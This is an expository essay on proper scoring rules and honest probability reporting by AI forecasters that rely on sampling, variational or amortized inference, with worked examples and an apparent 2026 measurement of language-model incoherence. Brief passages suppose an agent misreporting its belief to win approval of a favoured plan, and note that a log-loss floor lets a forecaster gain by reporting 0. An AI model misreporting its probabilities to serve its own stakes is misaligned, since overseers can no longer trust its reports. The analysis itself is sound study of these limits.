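# Do proper scoring rules still reward honesty when an AI's probabilities come from approximate inference?

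## What does a proper scoring rule promise, and what does it take for granted?

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and the eventual outcome into a score. Meteorologists, economists and machine-learning researchers use such rules and prefer *proper* ones, under which a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it holds. AI systems seldom have that probability available, so they estimate it, with some error, by random sampling, a simplified formula or a trained neural network. Proper scoring rules still favour the forecaster's best estimate given everything it has computed and knows about its own errors, though this can differ both from the number its procedure returns and from the one an ideal calculation would give. They do not guarantee that the forecaster computes carefully, and a small misreport lowers the expected score so little that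 a modest gain elsewhere can outweigh the loss.

### Scores that reward the truth

Take an event that either happens (y = 1) or does not (y = 0), and a forecaster who reports a probability q that it will. The two best-known scoring rules are these:

- The Brier score is the squared difference (q − y)². Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts.
- The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened: −ln q if the event occurs, −ln(1 − q) if it does not. It goes back to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952.

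Both are losses, so lower is better. The Brier loss for a yes-or-no event never exceeds 1, but the log loss is infinite if the forecaster gave zero probability to what happened. Some authors flip the sign and treat scores as rewards, as Gneiting and Raftery (2005) do in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a standard reference.

A scoring rule is proper if, whatever the forecaster's probability p, no report has a better expected score than p. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Propriety alone is a weak requirement, because even a rule that gives everyone the same score is proper, as Border points out in *Convexity and incentive design*. Gneiting and Raftery give a less trivial example, the zero-one score, which awards a point when the outcome the forecaster called most likely occurs. Under that rule, someone who believes the probability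 is 0.7 gets the same score by reporting 0.51, 0.7 or 0.99.

Some natural-looking scoring rules reward lying. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, imagines paying a weather forecaster the probability she gave to the weather that occurs. She believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. If she reports those probabilities, her expected payment is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54, but if she claims to be certain of sun, it rises to 0.70.

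The Brier score removes this temptation. Let the true probability be 0.7. A report of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and a report of 0.8 has 0.7 × 0.2² + 0.3 × 0.8² = 0.22. The general proof takes two lines:

expected loss = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster cannot change the second term, and the first is zero only when q = p, so the Brier score is strictly proper. The honest forecaster's remaining expected loss of 0.21 comes from the uncertainty of the event. Under the log score, the same two reports have expected losses of about 0.611 and 0.639.

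### The curve behind each rule

There are infinitely many strictly proper rules, and one construction yields essentially all of them. John McCarthy published a version of this result in 1956, though according to Border he gave no proof. Leonard Savage developed it in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery proved a much more general version.

The theorem is easiest to state with rewards. Let G(p) be the expected reward of a forecaster who believes p and says so. Apart from some technical conditions, a rule is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex (it curves upward everywhere) and the reward for a report q comes from the tangent to G at q. The height of that tangent above 1 is the reward if the event happens, and its height above 0 is the reward if it does not:

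reward if it happens = G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q)

reward if it does not = G(q) − qG′(q).

Putting in G(q) = −q(1 − q) gives −(1 − q)² and −q², which is the Brier score with its sign reversed.

Neyman explains geometrically why such a rule is proper. If a forecaster believes p but reports q, their expected score is the height at p of the tangent to the curve at q. If they report p, their expected score is the height of the curve itself at p. A strictly convex curve lies above each of its tangents except where they touch, so any other report has a lower expected score. In the running example, the curve has height −0.21 at 0.7, and the tangent drawn at 0.8 has height −0.22 there.

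That gap of 0.01 is the *score divergence*, the expected score lost by reporting q when the probability is p. For the Brier score it is (p − q)². For the log score it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), or about 0.028 in the example. Neyman notes that the divergence is also the amount an expert loses by sincerely believing q when the true probability is p. A lie and an honest mistake of the same size therefore reduce the expected score equally, and no one can tell from the score alone which occurred. Small errors of either kind reduce it very little. Being off by 0.01 loses only 0.0001 under the Brier score.

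Every strictly proper scoring rule gives the true probability the best expected score, but the penalties for other reports differ from rule to rule. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, stress that these rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Suppose the true probability is 0.01, and one forecaster reports 0 while another reports 0.05. Under the Brier score, their expected losses exceed the minimum by 0.0001 and 0.0016, so the forecaster who reported 0 does better. Under the log score, that forecaster's expected loss is infinite, while the other's exceeds the minimum by about 0.025. The choice of rule hardly matters for a forecaster that can always state the exact probability. A forecaster that works with approximations always misses the optimum, so the choice affects which errors it should try hardest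 to avoid.

### What the promise assumes

The two-line proof starts with a probability p and a forecaster who picks the report q that minimizes its expected loss. It assumes at least six things: the forecaster has a definite belief, it has access to that belief, it can report any number it likes, it gains nothing from the report apart from the score, its thinking takes no time or effort, and someone records the outcome correctly.

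A program that computes probabilities can have a belief it cannot access. Its prior, model and data together determine an *exact posterior*, the probability that follows from them by Bayes' rule, whether or not any computer could ever calculate it. In that mathematical sense the program has a definite belief, p. But it may have no way to find p, and then we need to define what counts as an honest report.

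The assumption that forecasters can report any probability they choose fails in more ordinary ways. A forecaster who believes 70% will answer 50% if the form offers only 0%, 50% and 100%. A program that prints whatever its inference routine returns doesn't choose its report, so an incentive can't change that report until somebody redesigns the program. Thinking also takes time and electricity, which a forecaster may prefer to save.

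An outside stake is anything the forecaster gains from its report besides the score, such as approval of a plan it favours. Suppose each extra 0.1 of reported probability brings a benefit worth 0.02 of Brier loss. A forecaster with belief p then chooses the report q that minimizes (q − p)² − 0.2q, which is q = p + 0.1, so a forecaster that believes 0.7 reports 0.8. The scoring rule is still proper, but the forecaster is no longer minimizing the score alone.

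*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) studies experts who win or lose something when the event itself occurs, as a farmer does when it rains. If the expert values money linearly, truth remains the best report, since the farmer's crop is worth the same whatever the farmer said about the rain. If the expert values money nonlinearly, the best report can be false even without such a stake. For example, suppose a forecaster receives 1 minus the Brier loss and values money by its square root, a common way to model risk aversion. If it believes the event has probability 0.7, its best report is about 0.65, because moving the report toward 0.5 brings the two possible payments closer together. Kadane and colleagues show that, without other stakes, this distortion vanishes as the payments shrink toward zero.

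A report can also differ from the agent's belief when the agent reweights probabilities before acting on them. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* finds that a proper rule elicits the reweighted probabilities from such agents. Anyone who knows the weighting can undo it and recover the belief. For a machine forecaster, it is probably simplest to assume that it minimizes expected loss, but this is an assumption about how somebody built or trained it.

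Proper scoring also requires an accurate record of the outcome. Neyman observes that paying for forecasts in this way depends on learning what happened, which is a problem for questions about the far future. If the record is wrong in a random tenth of cases, an event with probability 0.7 has a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 of being recorded as having happened, so the best report is 0.66. Strictly speaking, a proper rule elicits the probability of what the scorer will record. When a human judge decides whether an answer was correct, this is the probability that the judge will approve it.

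### Why forecasters approximate

Bayes' rule is simple. It multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then divides by the sum of these products over all hypotheses. In Neyman's example, a disease affects 0.1% of people, and a test comes up positive ten times as often for the sick as for the healthy. The two hypotheses are that a person is sick or healthy, and after a positive result the probability of disease is about 1%.

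That total can take too long to compute. Suppose an engineer wants to know which of 100 components in a machine have failed. Each is either working or broken, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses, or roughly 10³⁰. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years. If the components fail independently and each has its own sensor, the problem splits into 100 easy ones, but when failures cause one another and sensors respond to several parts at once, there may be no such shortcut. If the unknowns are continuous, the sum becomes an integral with one dimension for each unknown. Neyman attributes the intractability of exact Bayesian inference to this high-dimensional sum or integral. The alternative is *approximate inference*, any procedure that estimates the exact posterior because computing it would take too long. Its *raw output* is the number it returns before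 anyone corrects for its known errors.

Monte Carlo methods replace the sum over all hypotheses with a random sample of them. In the most common version, Markov chain Monte Carlo, the program starts from an arbitrary hypothesis and repeatedly moves to a new one by a random step that depends only on the current one. The designer chooses the steps so that, in the long run, the program visits each hypothesis in proportion to its posterior probability. *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output* (Krüger, Lerch and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways to get a forecast from such a run, which typically has thousands or tens of thousands of draws. The program can average the probabilities that the visited hypotheses give to the event, or it can simulate one outcome from each and count how often the event occurs. Counting adds avoidable randomness, but it works even when there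 is no formula for those probabilities. Either way, the result differs from run to run. This *sampling error* shrinks slowly as the number of draws grows. If the draws are independent and the true value is 0.7, counting 100 outcomes typically misses by about 0.05, and counting 10,000 by about 0.005.

Variational inference turns the sum into an optimization problem. The designer picks a family of simple distributions, often one that treats all the unknowns as independent. The program then searches for the member closest to the exact posterior, using a measure of distance that it can minimize without knowing the total. This is often much faster than sampling, but the exact posterior usually lies outside the family, so an error called *approximation bias* remains however long the search runs. For example, suppose the exact posterior for two quantities is a two-dimensional bell curve with a correlation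 of 0.9. The standard method with independent unknowns finds the right averages but makes each quantity's spread less than half of what it should be. Under the exact posterior, each quantity has a 16% chance of being more than one standard deviation above its average. The method puts the chance of the same event at about 1%.

Amortized inference does most of its computation in advance. Researchers draw many hypotheses from the prior, simulate data from each, and train a neural network to map data to probabilities. The network then needs only a single pass for each new case, so the computation used in training is spread over all later questions (hence "amortized"). The network's errors depend on its size, how long it was trained, and how closely the new case resembles the simulated ones. These errors can be hard to notice because a fixed network ordinarily returns the same number for the same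 input.

None of this concerns whether the model is good. Krüger and colleagues ask whether the score divergence between an approximation and the exact posterior forecast goes to zero as the number of draws grows, and leave aside whether the exact forecast is a good one. They note that a poor approximation to a badly specified posterior may predict better than a close one.

### An incentive or a training objective

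In amortized inference, the network's loss function is commonly a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery call this use estimation, where a proper rule is optimized to fit a model to data. They distinguish it from prediction, the weather forecaster's case, where a proper rule encourages the forecaster to be careful and honest.

Suppose a network cannot distinguish between ten cases, and the event happened in seven of them. If it outputs q for all ten, its average Brier loss is [7(1 − q)² + 3q²]/10, which is the earlier formula with p = 0.7. The loss is again lowest at q = 0.7, where it equals 0.21. Waghmare and Ziegel state the general result: a rule is strictly proper exactly when, for any relation between inputs and outcomes, only a model that gives the true conditional distribution of the outcome for almost every input minimizes the expected score. With the log score, minimizing the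 average score is the same as fitting by maximum likelihood, the most widely used method in statistics.

But p means something different in training than it does for an agent that chooses its report. For the agent, p is its own belief, which may be far from the truth, and the scoring rule gives it no incentive to misstate that belief. In training, p is how often an outcome occurs in the source of the data, given the network's input. An optimization algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, so we don't have to assume that the network has beliefs or an interest in its score.

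Stakes and attitudes to risk no longer matter as long as the network is only a function being adjusted. Training instead requires enough data, a network flexible enough to represent the right answer, an algorithm that gets close to the minimum, and new cases that come from the same source as the old ones. Outcomes must still be recorded correctly, because a network trained on faulty labels learns the frequencies of those labels.

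So when an AI outputs 0.8 and the right number is 0.7, the fix depends on the cause. If a network outputs 0.8 because training stopped too early, more training may bring it down. More computation will not help if an agent believes 0.7 but reports 0.8 to gain something it values more than the 0.01 of expected Brier score it loses by misreporting.

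## What is an honest report when a forecaster cannot compute its own posterior?

To call a report of 0.8 a misreport, we need to know what the forecaster believes. This is hard to say of a program that approximates. Suppose a program has to state the probability that a bridge will close for repairs this year. Its prior, its model and the inspection data determine an exact posterior, but the program can't calculate it. Instead it draws ten independent samples from that posterior, simulates the coming year from each, and finds that the bridge stays open in all ten. Three different numbers could now count as its belief:

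- The exact posterior, p, is a fixed number between 0 and 1 that nobody knows.
- The raw output is 0, the share of simulated years in which the bridge closed.
- The best attainable report is 1/12, or about 0.083, if the program had no idea beforehand what p would be.

The exact posterior is a good standard for judging the program's accuracy but not its honesty, because the program could match it only by luck. Repeating the raw output is possible but only looks candid, because a probability of 0 means that the bridge cannot close, and ten simulations are far too few to establish that. If p were 0.1, all ten would still show an open bridge about 35% of the time.

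### Why the best report is 1/12

Before sampling, the program treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The chance of ten draws without a closure is (1 − p)¹⁰, so Bayes' rule weights each value of p in proportion to that chance. The average of p under those weights is 1/12. More generally, k closures in n draws give an average of (k + 1)/(n + 2), a formula Pierre-Simon Laplace derived in the eighteenth century.

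If the program reports q, its expected Brier loss is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². It doesn't know p, so it has to average this loss over the values p might have. The loss is linear in p, so only the average value of p, m, matters. The earlier proof of propriety then holds with m in place of p, and the best report is q = m. The same argument works for every strictly proper score, because the expected score is always linear in p. Under any such score, m is therefore the best report the program can make, provided that it minimizes its expected loss given what it has computed.

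In the bridge example, reporting 1/12 has an expected Brier loss of 0.076, and reporting 0 has an expected loss of 0.083. Under the log score, the expected losses are 0.287 and infinity. The second is infinite because the program's own probability of a closure is 1/12, and a report of 0 incurs an infinite loss if a closure occurs.

The best attainable report is also the program's best guess at the exact posterior p, at least if we measure closeness by the score's own divergence. Neyman cites a general result that the expected score divergence from an unknown target is smallest at the target's average value. Even with this report, the program expects to lose about 0.006 more than it would if it knew p, because of its sampling error.

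So a proper score can reward a forecaster for departing from its raw output, and doing so isn't dishonest. Someone whose thermometer reads two degrees low adds two degrees before telling a friend the temperature. The honest answer depends on the question, though. If an engineer asks how many of the simulations ended in a closure, the honest answer is the raw count, none out of ten.

The figure of 1/12 also depends on the program's information before sampling. Suppose the exact posterior for questions like this has averaged about 1% in its records, and the program represents this with a prior proportional to (1 − p)⁹⁸. After ten draws without a closure, its best report is then 1/110, or about 0.009. Honest reports from two programs with identical draws can therefore differ by a factor of about nine.

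### The correction is another inference

Correcting 0 to 1/12 was itself Bayesian inference, requiring a prior over p, a likelihood and an integral. It was easy only because the draws were independent and the prior was uniform. Successive draws from a Markov chain are correlated, and the chain may have missed a whole region of plausible hypotheses. A sensible prior over p depends on how exact posteriors turn out for similar questions, which the program may never have learned. Accounting for all this exactly could be harder than the original problem. The program would then have to approximate the correction, and the errors in that approximation would also need correcting, and so on. If finding the best attainable report requires completing this series of corrections, the program can no more compute that report than it can the exact posterior.

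The program already has the prior, the model and the data, which together determine p, so more computation could resolve its uncertainty about p. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) calls this kind of uncertainty *logical*, and distinguishes it from *empirical* uncertainty, which only observation can resolve. Its example is a computer whose program we know but whose output we don't. Our uncertainty is empirical if the output depends on a coin toss we didn't see, and logical if it depends on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, which we haven't calculated.

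Standard probability theory does not allow logical uncertainty. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies that it is, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. By the same reasoning, a perfect Bayesian would already know p and could not treat all its values as equally likely. The calculation that produced 1/12 therefore uses probabilities that the standard theory forbids, and these need a separate justification.

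### Four replies

The statistician I. J. Good accepted that such probabilities change as the thinker thinks. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), in 1977 he called estimates made in limited time *dynamic probabilities*. Suppose the bridge program runs another 90 simulations and three of them show a closure. Laplace's formula now gives 4/102, or about 0.039. The bridge and the inspection data haven't changed, and both reports were honest when the program made them. On this view the regress stops when the program stops computing, because an honest report only has to match the program's state at that moment. However, we can't expect dynamic probabilities to obey the laws of probability, because obeying them takes computation. The idea also doesn't specify which numbers a good reasoner would have reached by then.

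*Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking 2012, a reprint of a 1967 paper) opens with a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The standard theory requires this person to compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Hacking relaxes the rules so that people need not be certain of a logical truth until they know that it is one. The bridge program may then spread its probability over every value of p that no computation has ruled out, and the argument for m holds. However, as Garrabrant and colleagues object, the relaxed rules do not settle which probabilities to assign before a proof is found. A program that started with a strange enough prior could report 0.9 after ten draws without a closure and still satisfy them.

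Garrabrant and colleagues propose a stricter standard, which they call *logical induction*. Their algorithm gives a probability to every sentence in a formal language and revises these probabilities each day. Each probability works like the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Traders buy and sell these shares at the current prices while a slow process of deduction supplies theorems as it proves them. A trader is any strategy a program can compute in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. The prices form a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

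"Logical Induction" shows how to construct such prices. For any single trader, there are prices at which it doesn't trade. The algorithm merges a growing list of traders into one and each day finds prices at which the merged trader doesn't trade.

This removes the separate levels of the regress. "The exact posterior for the bridge is above 0.05" is a sentence about the output of a long computation, so it has a price like any other sentence. A rule for correcting the prices is a trader, and so is a rule for correcting those corrections. If the algorithm kept pricing some recognizable group of sentences too low, a trader could buy them and get richer without limit, which the criterion forbids. Garrabrant and colleagues prove, for example, that if the digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10%.

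Their algorithm has the first twelve of the seventeen properties they collect from earlier work on logical uncertainty. No algorithm could have all seventeen, because some conflict. They consider the algorithm impractical because it uses resources inefficiently and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. *ARCHES* also notes that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a given task. The theory therefore can't be used to work out what the bridge program should report this afternoon.

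*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a related idea to decisions. Suppose an agent must choose between a sure payment of 0.6 and a payment equal to the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, either 0 or 1. The only way to follow Bayesian decision theory here is to calculate the digit. If no feasible calculation predicts it better than a coin toss, the sensible choice is to take the 0.6.

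Their agent faces an endless series of choices and has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and predicts its reward. The theory requires that, in the long run, the agent's estimates not exceed the rewards it gets, on average. It also requires the agent to keep testing any hypothesis that keeps predicting more than the agent expects, by sometimes choosing the option it recommends. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the total amount by which rewards in those tests fall short of its predictions grows without limit. In a long series of bets on unpredictable binary digits of π, an agent that meets both requirements learns to value each digit at one half.

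Forecasting fits this framework if the options are reports and the rewards come from a proper score. One hypothesis might be "report 1/12 whenever ten draws show no event." Suppose one in twelve such events occurs, and the agent can compute nothing that helps predict which ones. Their theorem about options with unpredictable payoffs implies that the agent's long-run average score is at least as good as this rule's. Under a strictly proper score, the agent can achieve this only if nearly all its reports are close to 1/12.

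The theory also has its own version of the regress. Suppose the list contains every hypothesis that a program can compute within a certain time limit, which may grow from one choice to the next. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, outside some trivial cases, an agent that meets both requirements cannot itself run within that limit. If it could, the list would include a hypothesis that always recommends an option the agent is about to turn down and predicts the highest possible reward for it. The agent would never choose that option, so it could never gather the evidence it needs to reject the hypothesis. But the agent only has to exceed the limit by a factor that grows arbitrarily slowly. A forecaster can therefore check every correction that takes slightly less time to run than the forecaster itself, though not every correction that takes the same time.

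None of this proves that 1/12 is right for one particular bridge. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory can determine what odds we should offer a colleague on Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem about prime numbers. Their agent must eventually bet at 50–50 odds on remote binary digits of π, but its early bets may use other odds.

I think the regress objection is right that the best attainable report depends on where the computation stopped and what the forecaster initially assumed. But it does not justify reporting the raw output, because a rough correction is usually better than none. Under the Brier score, every report between 0 and 2m has a lower expected loss than 0, which in the bridge example means any number between 0 and 1/6. Under the log score, every report strictly between 0 and 1 does better than 0, as long as the program gives a closure some chance. An honest report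 is then the number the forecaster would itself bet on when it stops computing, and whether it should have computed for longer is a separate question.

### Answers that contradict each other

If the program uses a separate approximation for each of several related questions, its probabilities may not be *coherent*. A set of probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them.

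A forecaster that gives 0.6 to an event and 0.6 to its negation has a total Brier loss of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whether or not the event happens. Reporting 0.5 for both would reduce the loss by 0.02, to 0.50, in either case.

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, consider any continuous, strictly proper score summed over a finite list of events. They prove that for every incoherent forecast, there is a coherent one with a lower total loss whatever happens. If a forecast is coherent, no other forecast does at least as well in every possible case. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) extends the result to many scores that are not simple sums over events.

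Predd and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two events, one of which implies the other. Let these be heavy rain and any rain at all. A forecast of 0.95 for heavy rain and 0.55 for any rain is incoherent, since heavy rain is rain. A forecast of 0.6 and 0.9 has a lower Brier loss in all three possible cases:

| What happens | Loss for 0.6 and 0.9 | Loss for 0.95 and 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 0.17 | 0.205 |
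| Light rain | 0.37 | 1.105 |
| No rain | 1.17 | 1.205 |

The proof represents each possible outcome as a point with a coordinate of 1 for every event that happens and 0 for every event that doesn't. Bruno de Finetti showed that the coherent forecasts are exactly the weighted averages of these points. For an event and its negation, the possible outcomes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts are the points on the line between them. An incoherent forecast lies outside this set. Moving it to the nearest point in the set, as measured by the divergence associated with the score, brings it closer to every possible outcome. For example, the nearest point to (0.6, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.5). The squared distance between them is 0.02, which is the penalty the forecaster could have avoided whichever outcome occurred.

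### A better forecast that the forecaster cannot find

The theorem guarantees that a better forecast exists, but finding it can be as hard as the problem the forecaster was trying to avoid. With n events, there can be 2ⁿ possible outcomes to average over. Even checking whether a forecast is coherent can be intractable. Suppose a forecaster gives probability 1 to each of a long list of statements about a machine, such as "the pump or the valve has failed" and "the valve or the sensor works." These probabilities are coherent only if some combination of working and broken parts makes all the statements true. Deciding whether such a combination exists is the satisfiability problem, which no known method solves quickly in every case.

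An incoherent forecast can be the best one attainable. Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5 to two events, not having discovered that they are logically equivalent. Reporting 0.4 for both would reduce its total Brier loss by 0.02 whatever happened. But as far as the forecaster knows, one event might happen without the other, and the change would increase its loss if only the second happened. In Hacking's terms, its probabilities are coherent over the possibilities it has not yet ruled out. This reasoning does not justify giving 0.6 to an event and 0.6 to its negation if the forecaster can recognize a negation.

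Getting closer to coherence can help even when full coherence is out of reach. The philosophers Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel show that, for a broad class of proper scores, moving an incoherent forecast any part of the way straight toward the nearest coherent one lowers its loss whatever happens. For instance, moving from 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.55 and 0.55, halfway to the coherent 0.5 and 0.5, reduces the loss from 0.52 to 0.505, which is three quarters of the reduction from the full move. Konek, in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, adds that in Staffel's version a suitable small adjustment also reduces the guaranteed profit a bettor could make from someone who acts on the probabilities, although he thinks her argument needs a small change.

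When total loss is a sum over events, a forecaster can lower it by repairing a few answers at a time, without finding the nearest coherent forecast for the whole list, which may be intractable. Suppose it notices that two of its thousand questions are negations of each other, but its probabilities for them don't add up to 1. If it moves those two probabilities to the nearest pair that does, their combined loss is certain to fall and the loss on the other 998 questions stays the same. The new answers may be inconsistent with others in the list, but the total loss is still lower.

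The direction of the repair matters, however. A forecaster could also replace 0.6 and 0.6 with 0.9 and 0.1, which is coherent but has a loss of 1.62 if the event doesn't happen. The decision theorist Boris Babic argues against De Bona and Staffel that comparisons between incoherent agents depend too much on luck.

Making judgments more coherent can also make them less accurate. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* describes judging which of two cities is larger by comparing them on the most reliable clue, such as whether each has an airport, and moving to the next clue only if they tie. These judgments never form a cycle, but one clue can outweigh all the others. Continuing until one city leads by two clues is probably more accurate, but it can rank city A above B, B above C, and C above A. The paper also argues that people who choose among many methods to suit the problem tend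 to be more accurate and less consistent.

The same can happen with programs that use a different approximation for each question. A forecaster that gives 0.9 to an event and 0.2 to its negation is incoherent, but if the event happens, its loss is 0.05. A forecaster that gives 0.5 to everything is coherent on such pairs but has a loss of 0.50 on each pair. Repairing an inconsistency in a given set of answers helps, but choosing a method because its answers are consistent may not help.

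### How incoherent are language models?

Li, He and Li (2026) measured this in September 2026 for *Beyond Calibration*. They tested Jev, a commercial model from the company TypeSafe that answers questions with probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, a language model with downloadable weights. They used 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. In 100 of the items, the models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For every label, the researchers asked whether it applied and, in a separate request, whether it did not apply. This gave 480 pairs of probabilities, and each pair should add up to 1.

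Qwen's probabilities came from two methods. One read off the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its answer. The other asked it to write out its probabilities, a form of verbalized confidence. On average, the sum of each pair differed from 1 by 0.064 for Jev, 0.122 for Qwen's written probabilities, and 0.293 for its first-word probabilities.

Random variation explains little of this. When the researchers repeated their questions to Jev, its answers varied only enough to produce an average miss of 0.013 in a coherent system. Jev also gave too much probability to individual labels, so its answers for an item's three labels added up to 1.14 on average.

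These misses give a minimum for how much the Brier score could be improved. If a pair of answers adds up to 1 + e, subtracting e/2 from each lowers the pair's total score by e²/2, whatever the outcome. The average reduction would be at least 0.002 per pair for Jev, 0.007 for Qwen's written probabilities and 0.043 for its first-word probabilities. Small inconsistencies, like small misreports, add very little to the score because the penalty grows with the square of their size.

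Some of the inconsistency may come from wording. When Li and colleagues described the same event to Jev as "not X" and as "either Y or Z", its answers differed by 0.060 on average, nearly as much as its average inconsistency on negations. The inconsistency also varies between models. Li and colleagues cite another study in which GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its negation added up to almost exactly 1.

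A sampler's raw output is a single number, but Qwen has two for each question, its first-word probability and its written probability, and they err in opposite directions. The first-word probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to 0.74 on average, and in 196 of the 480 pairs Qwen leaned toward "no" on both. The written probabilities for the same pairs added up to 1.05. Someone who wants the model's best attainable report would have to learn from experience how much weight to give each output.

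## What happens to the promise when repeated runs give different probabilities?

Even if a forecaster's answer can be read only one way, the forecaster may give different probabilities when asked the same question twice. Suppose a program's exact posterior for an event is 0.3, but its sampler returns 0.2 on one run and 0.4 on the next. A strictly proper score still has its best expected value at 0.3, so the noise worsens the expected score, though averaging several runs usually recovers most of the loss. The loss is modest under the Brier score, but under the log score the expected loss can be infinite if there is any chance that a run returns 0 or 1.

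### Bias and variance

For a fixed report q, the expected Brier loss exceeds its minimum by (q − p)². Now let the report be random and call it Q. Assume that the randomness comes from something like a random number generator, which carries no information about whether the event will happen. The expected excess is then the average of (Q − p)² over all runs, which splits into two parts:

expected excess loss = (average of Q − p)² + variance of Q.

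The first part is the squared bias and the second is the variance of the reports. If p is 0.3 and the reports average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1, each part adds 0.01.

A program that estimates p by counting how often the event occurs in m independent draws has no bias, and its variance is p(1 − p)/m. With p = 0.3 and m = 10, the variance is 0.021, which raises the expected loss from 0.21 to 0.231. In general, using m draws multiplies the smallest possible expected loss by 1 + 1/m, so ten draws raise it by 10% and a hundred raise it by 1%. Correlated draws from a Markov chain reduce the variance less than the same number of independent draws. If the correlation between neighbouring draws is 0.9 and decays geometrically, it takes about 190 of them to match ten independent ones.

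A forecaster can sometimes lower its total loss by accepting a little bias. Laplace's formula, which turned 0 into 1/12 for the bridge, also pulls other shares toward one half. With p = 0.3 and ten draws, its reports average 0.333 and vary less than the raw shares, so the excess falls from 0.021 to 0.016. But if p is 0.01, the excess rises from 0.001 to 0.007. The correction can increase the loss if most events of this kind are rare.

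Deliberately adding noise never helps under a strictly proper score, because if every report in a random mixture is worse than p, the mixture is also worse than p.

### Reports of zero

Suppose p is 0.01 and the program estimates it as the fraction of 50 independent draws in which the event occurs. The chance that the event occurs in none of them, so that the program reports 0, is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. The expected Brier score is only 0.0002 worse than if the program had reported p exactly. But the expected log loss is infinite, because the event still happens 1% of the time when the program reports 0.

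Taking more draws makes a report of 0 rarer, but the expected log loss is still infinite for any finite number of draws and any p strictly between 0 and 1. With 1,000 draws, the program reports 0 only about once in 23,000 runs.

Evaluators often limit large losses by setting a minimum probability, or floor. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a benchmark for language models that forecast, computes log loss with a floor of 0.001, so the loss on a question cannot exceed about 6.9. But a floor can make the score improper. If the scorer applies it only to the probability reported for the outcome that occurred, a forecaster that believes an event has probability 0.002 has an expected loss of 0.0144 if it reports 0.002 and 0.0138 if it reports 0.

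The forecaster is safer correcting its own report. With Laplace's formula, the program reports 1/52 after 50 draws without an event. When p is 0.01, its expected excess log loss across runs is about 0.009, which is finite but far from negligible compared with the honest minimum of 0.056.

### Why averaging runs helps

Suppose two runs give an event probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8. If the event happens, their Brier losses are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10, while reporting the average probability, 0.7, gives a loss of 0.09. If the event doesn't happen, the two runs have an average loss of 0.50, while reporting 0.7 gives a loss of 0.49. In both cases, reporting the average lowers the loss by 0.01, which is the variance of the two reports around their average.

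This works because the Brier loss and the log loss are both convex functions of the report. Their graphs curve upward, so the loss at the average of several different reports is lower than the average of their losses. Averaging also prevents a report of 0 unless every run gives 0.

Averaging R independent runs divides the variance by R but does not change the bias. In the earlier example, where the reports average 0.4 and p is 0.3, the expected excess is 0.02 for one run and 0.011 for ten, and it cannot fall below 0.01 however many runs are averaged.

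The spherical score is strictly proper but not convex in the report. It rewards a forecaster with the probability it gave to what happened, divided by √(q² + (1 − q)²), where q is the reported probability of the event. Suppose two runs report 0 and 0.2. If the event happens, their rewards average 0.121, but a report of 0.1 earns only 0.110. If it doesn't happen, averaging the reports raises the reward from 0.985 to 0.994. Averaging these two runs therefore lowers the expected reward if the true probability is above about 0.45, in which case both runs were far too low. Near the true probability, the expected spherical loss does curve upward, so averaging is risky only for badly biased runs.

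### Four ways to use the same draws

For a program that counts independent draws, averaging ten runs of 100 draws is the same as one run of 1,000. But counting is often a wasteful way to use draws. Krüger and colleagues compared the alternatives for forecasts that give a whole probability distribution for a quantity, such as next quarter's economic growth. They call a method *consistent* for a given score if the score divergence of its forecast from the exact posterior forecast goes to zero, with probability 1, as the number of draws grows.

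The program can produce such a forecast in four ways, which extend the averaging and counting described earlier:

- It can average the distributions that the visited hypotheses imply.
- It can simulate one value from each hypothesis and use the values as they are, giving each the same weight.
- It can smooth the simulated values by replacing each with a small bump and adding up the bumps.
- It can fit a single bell curve to the mean and spread of the simulated values.

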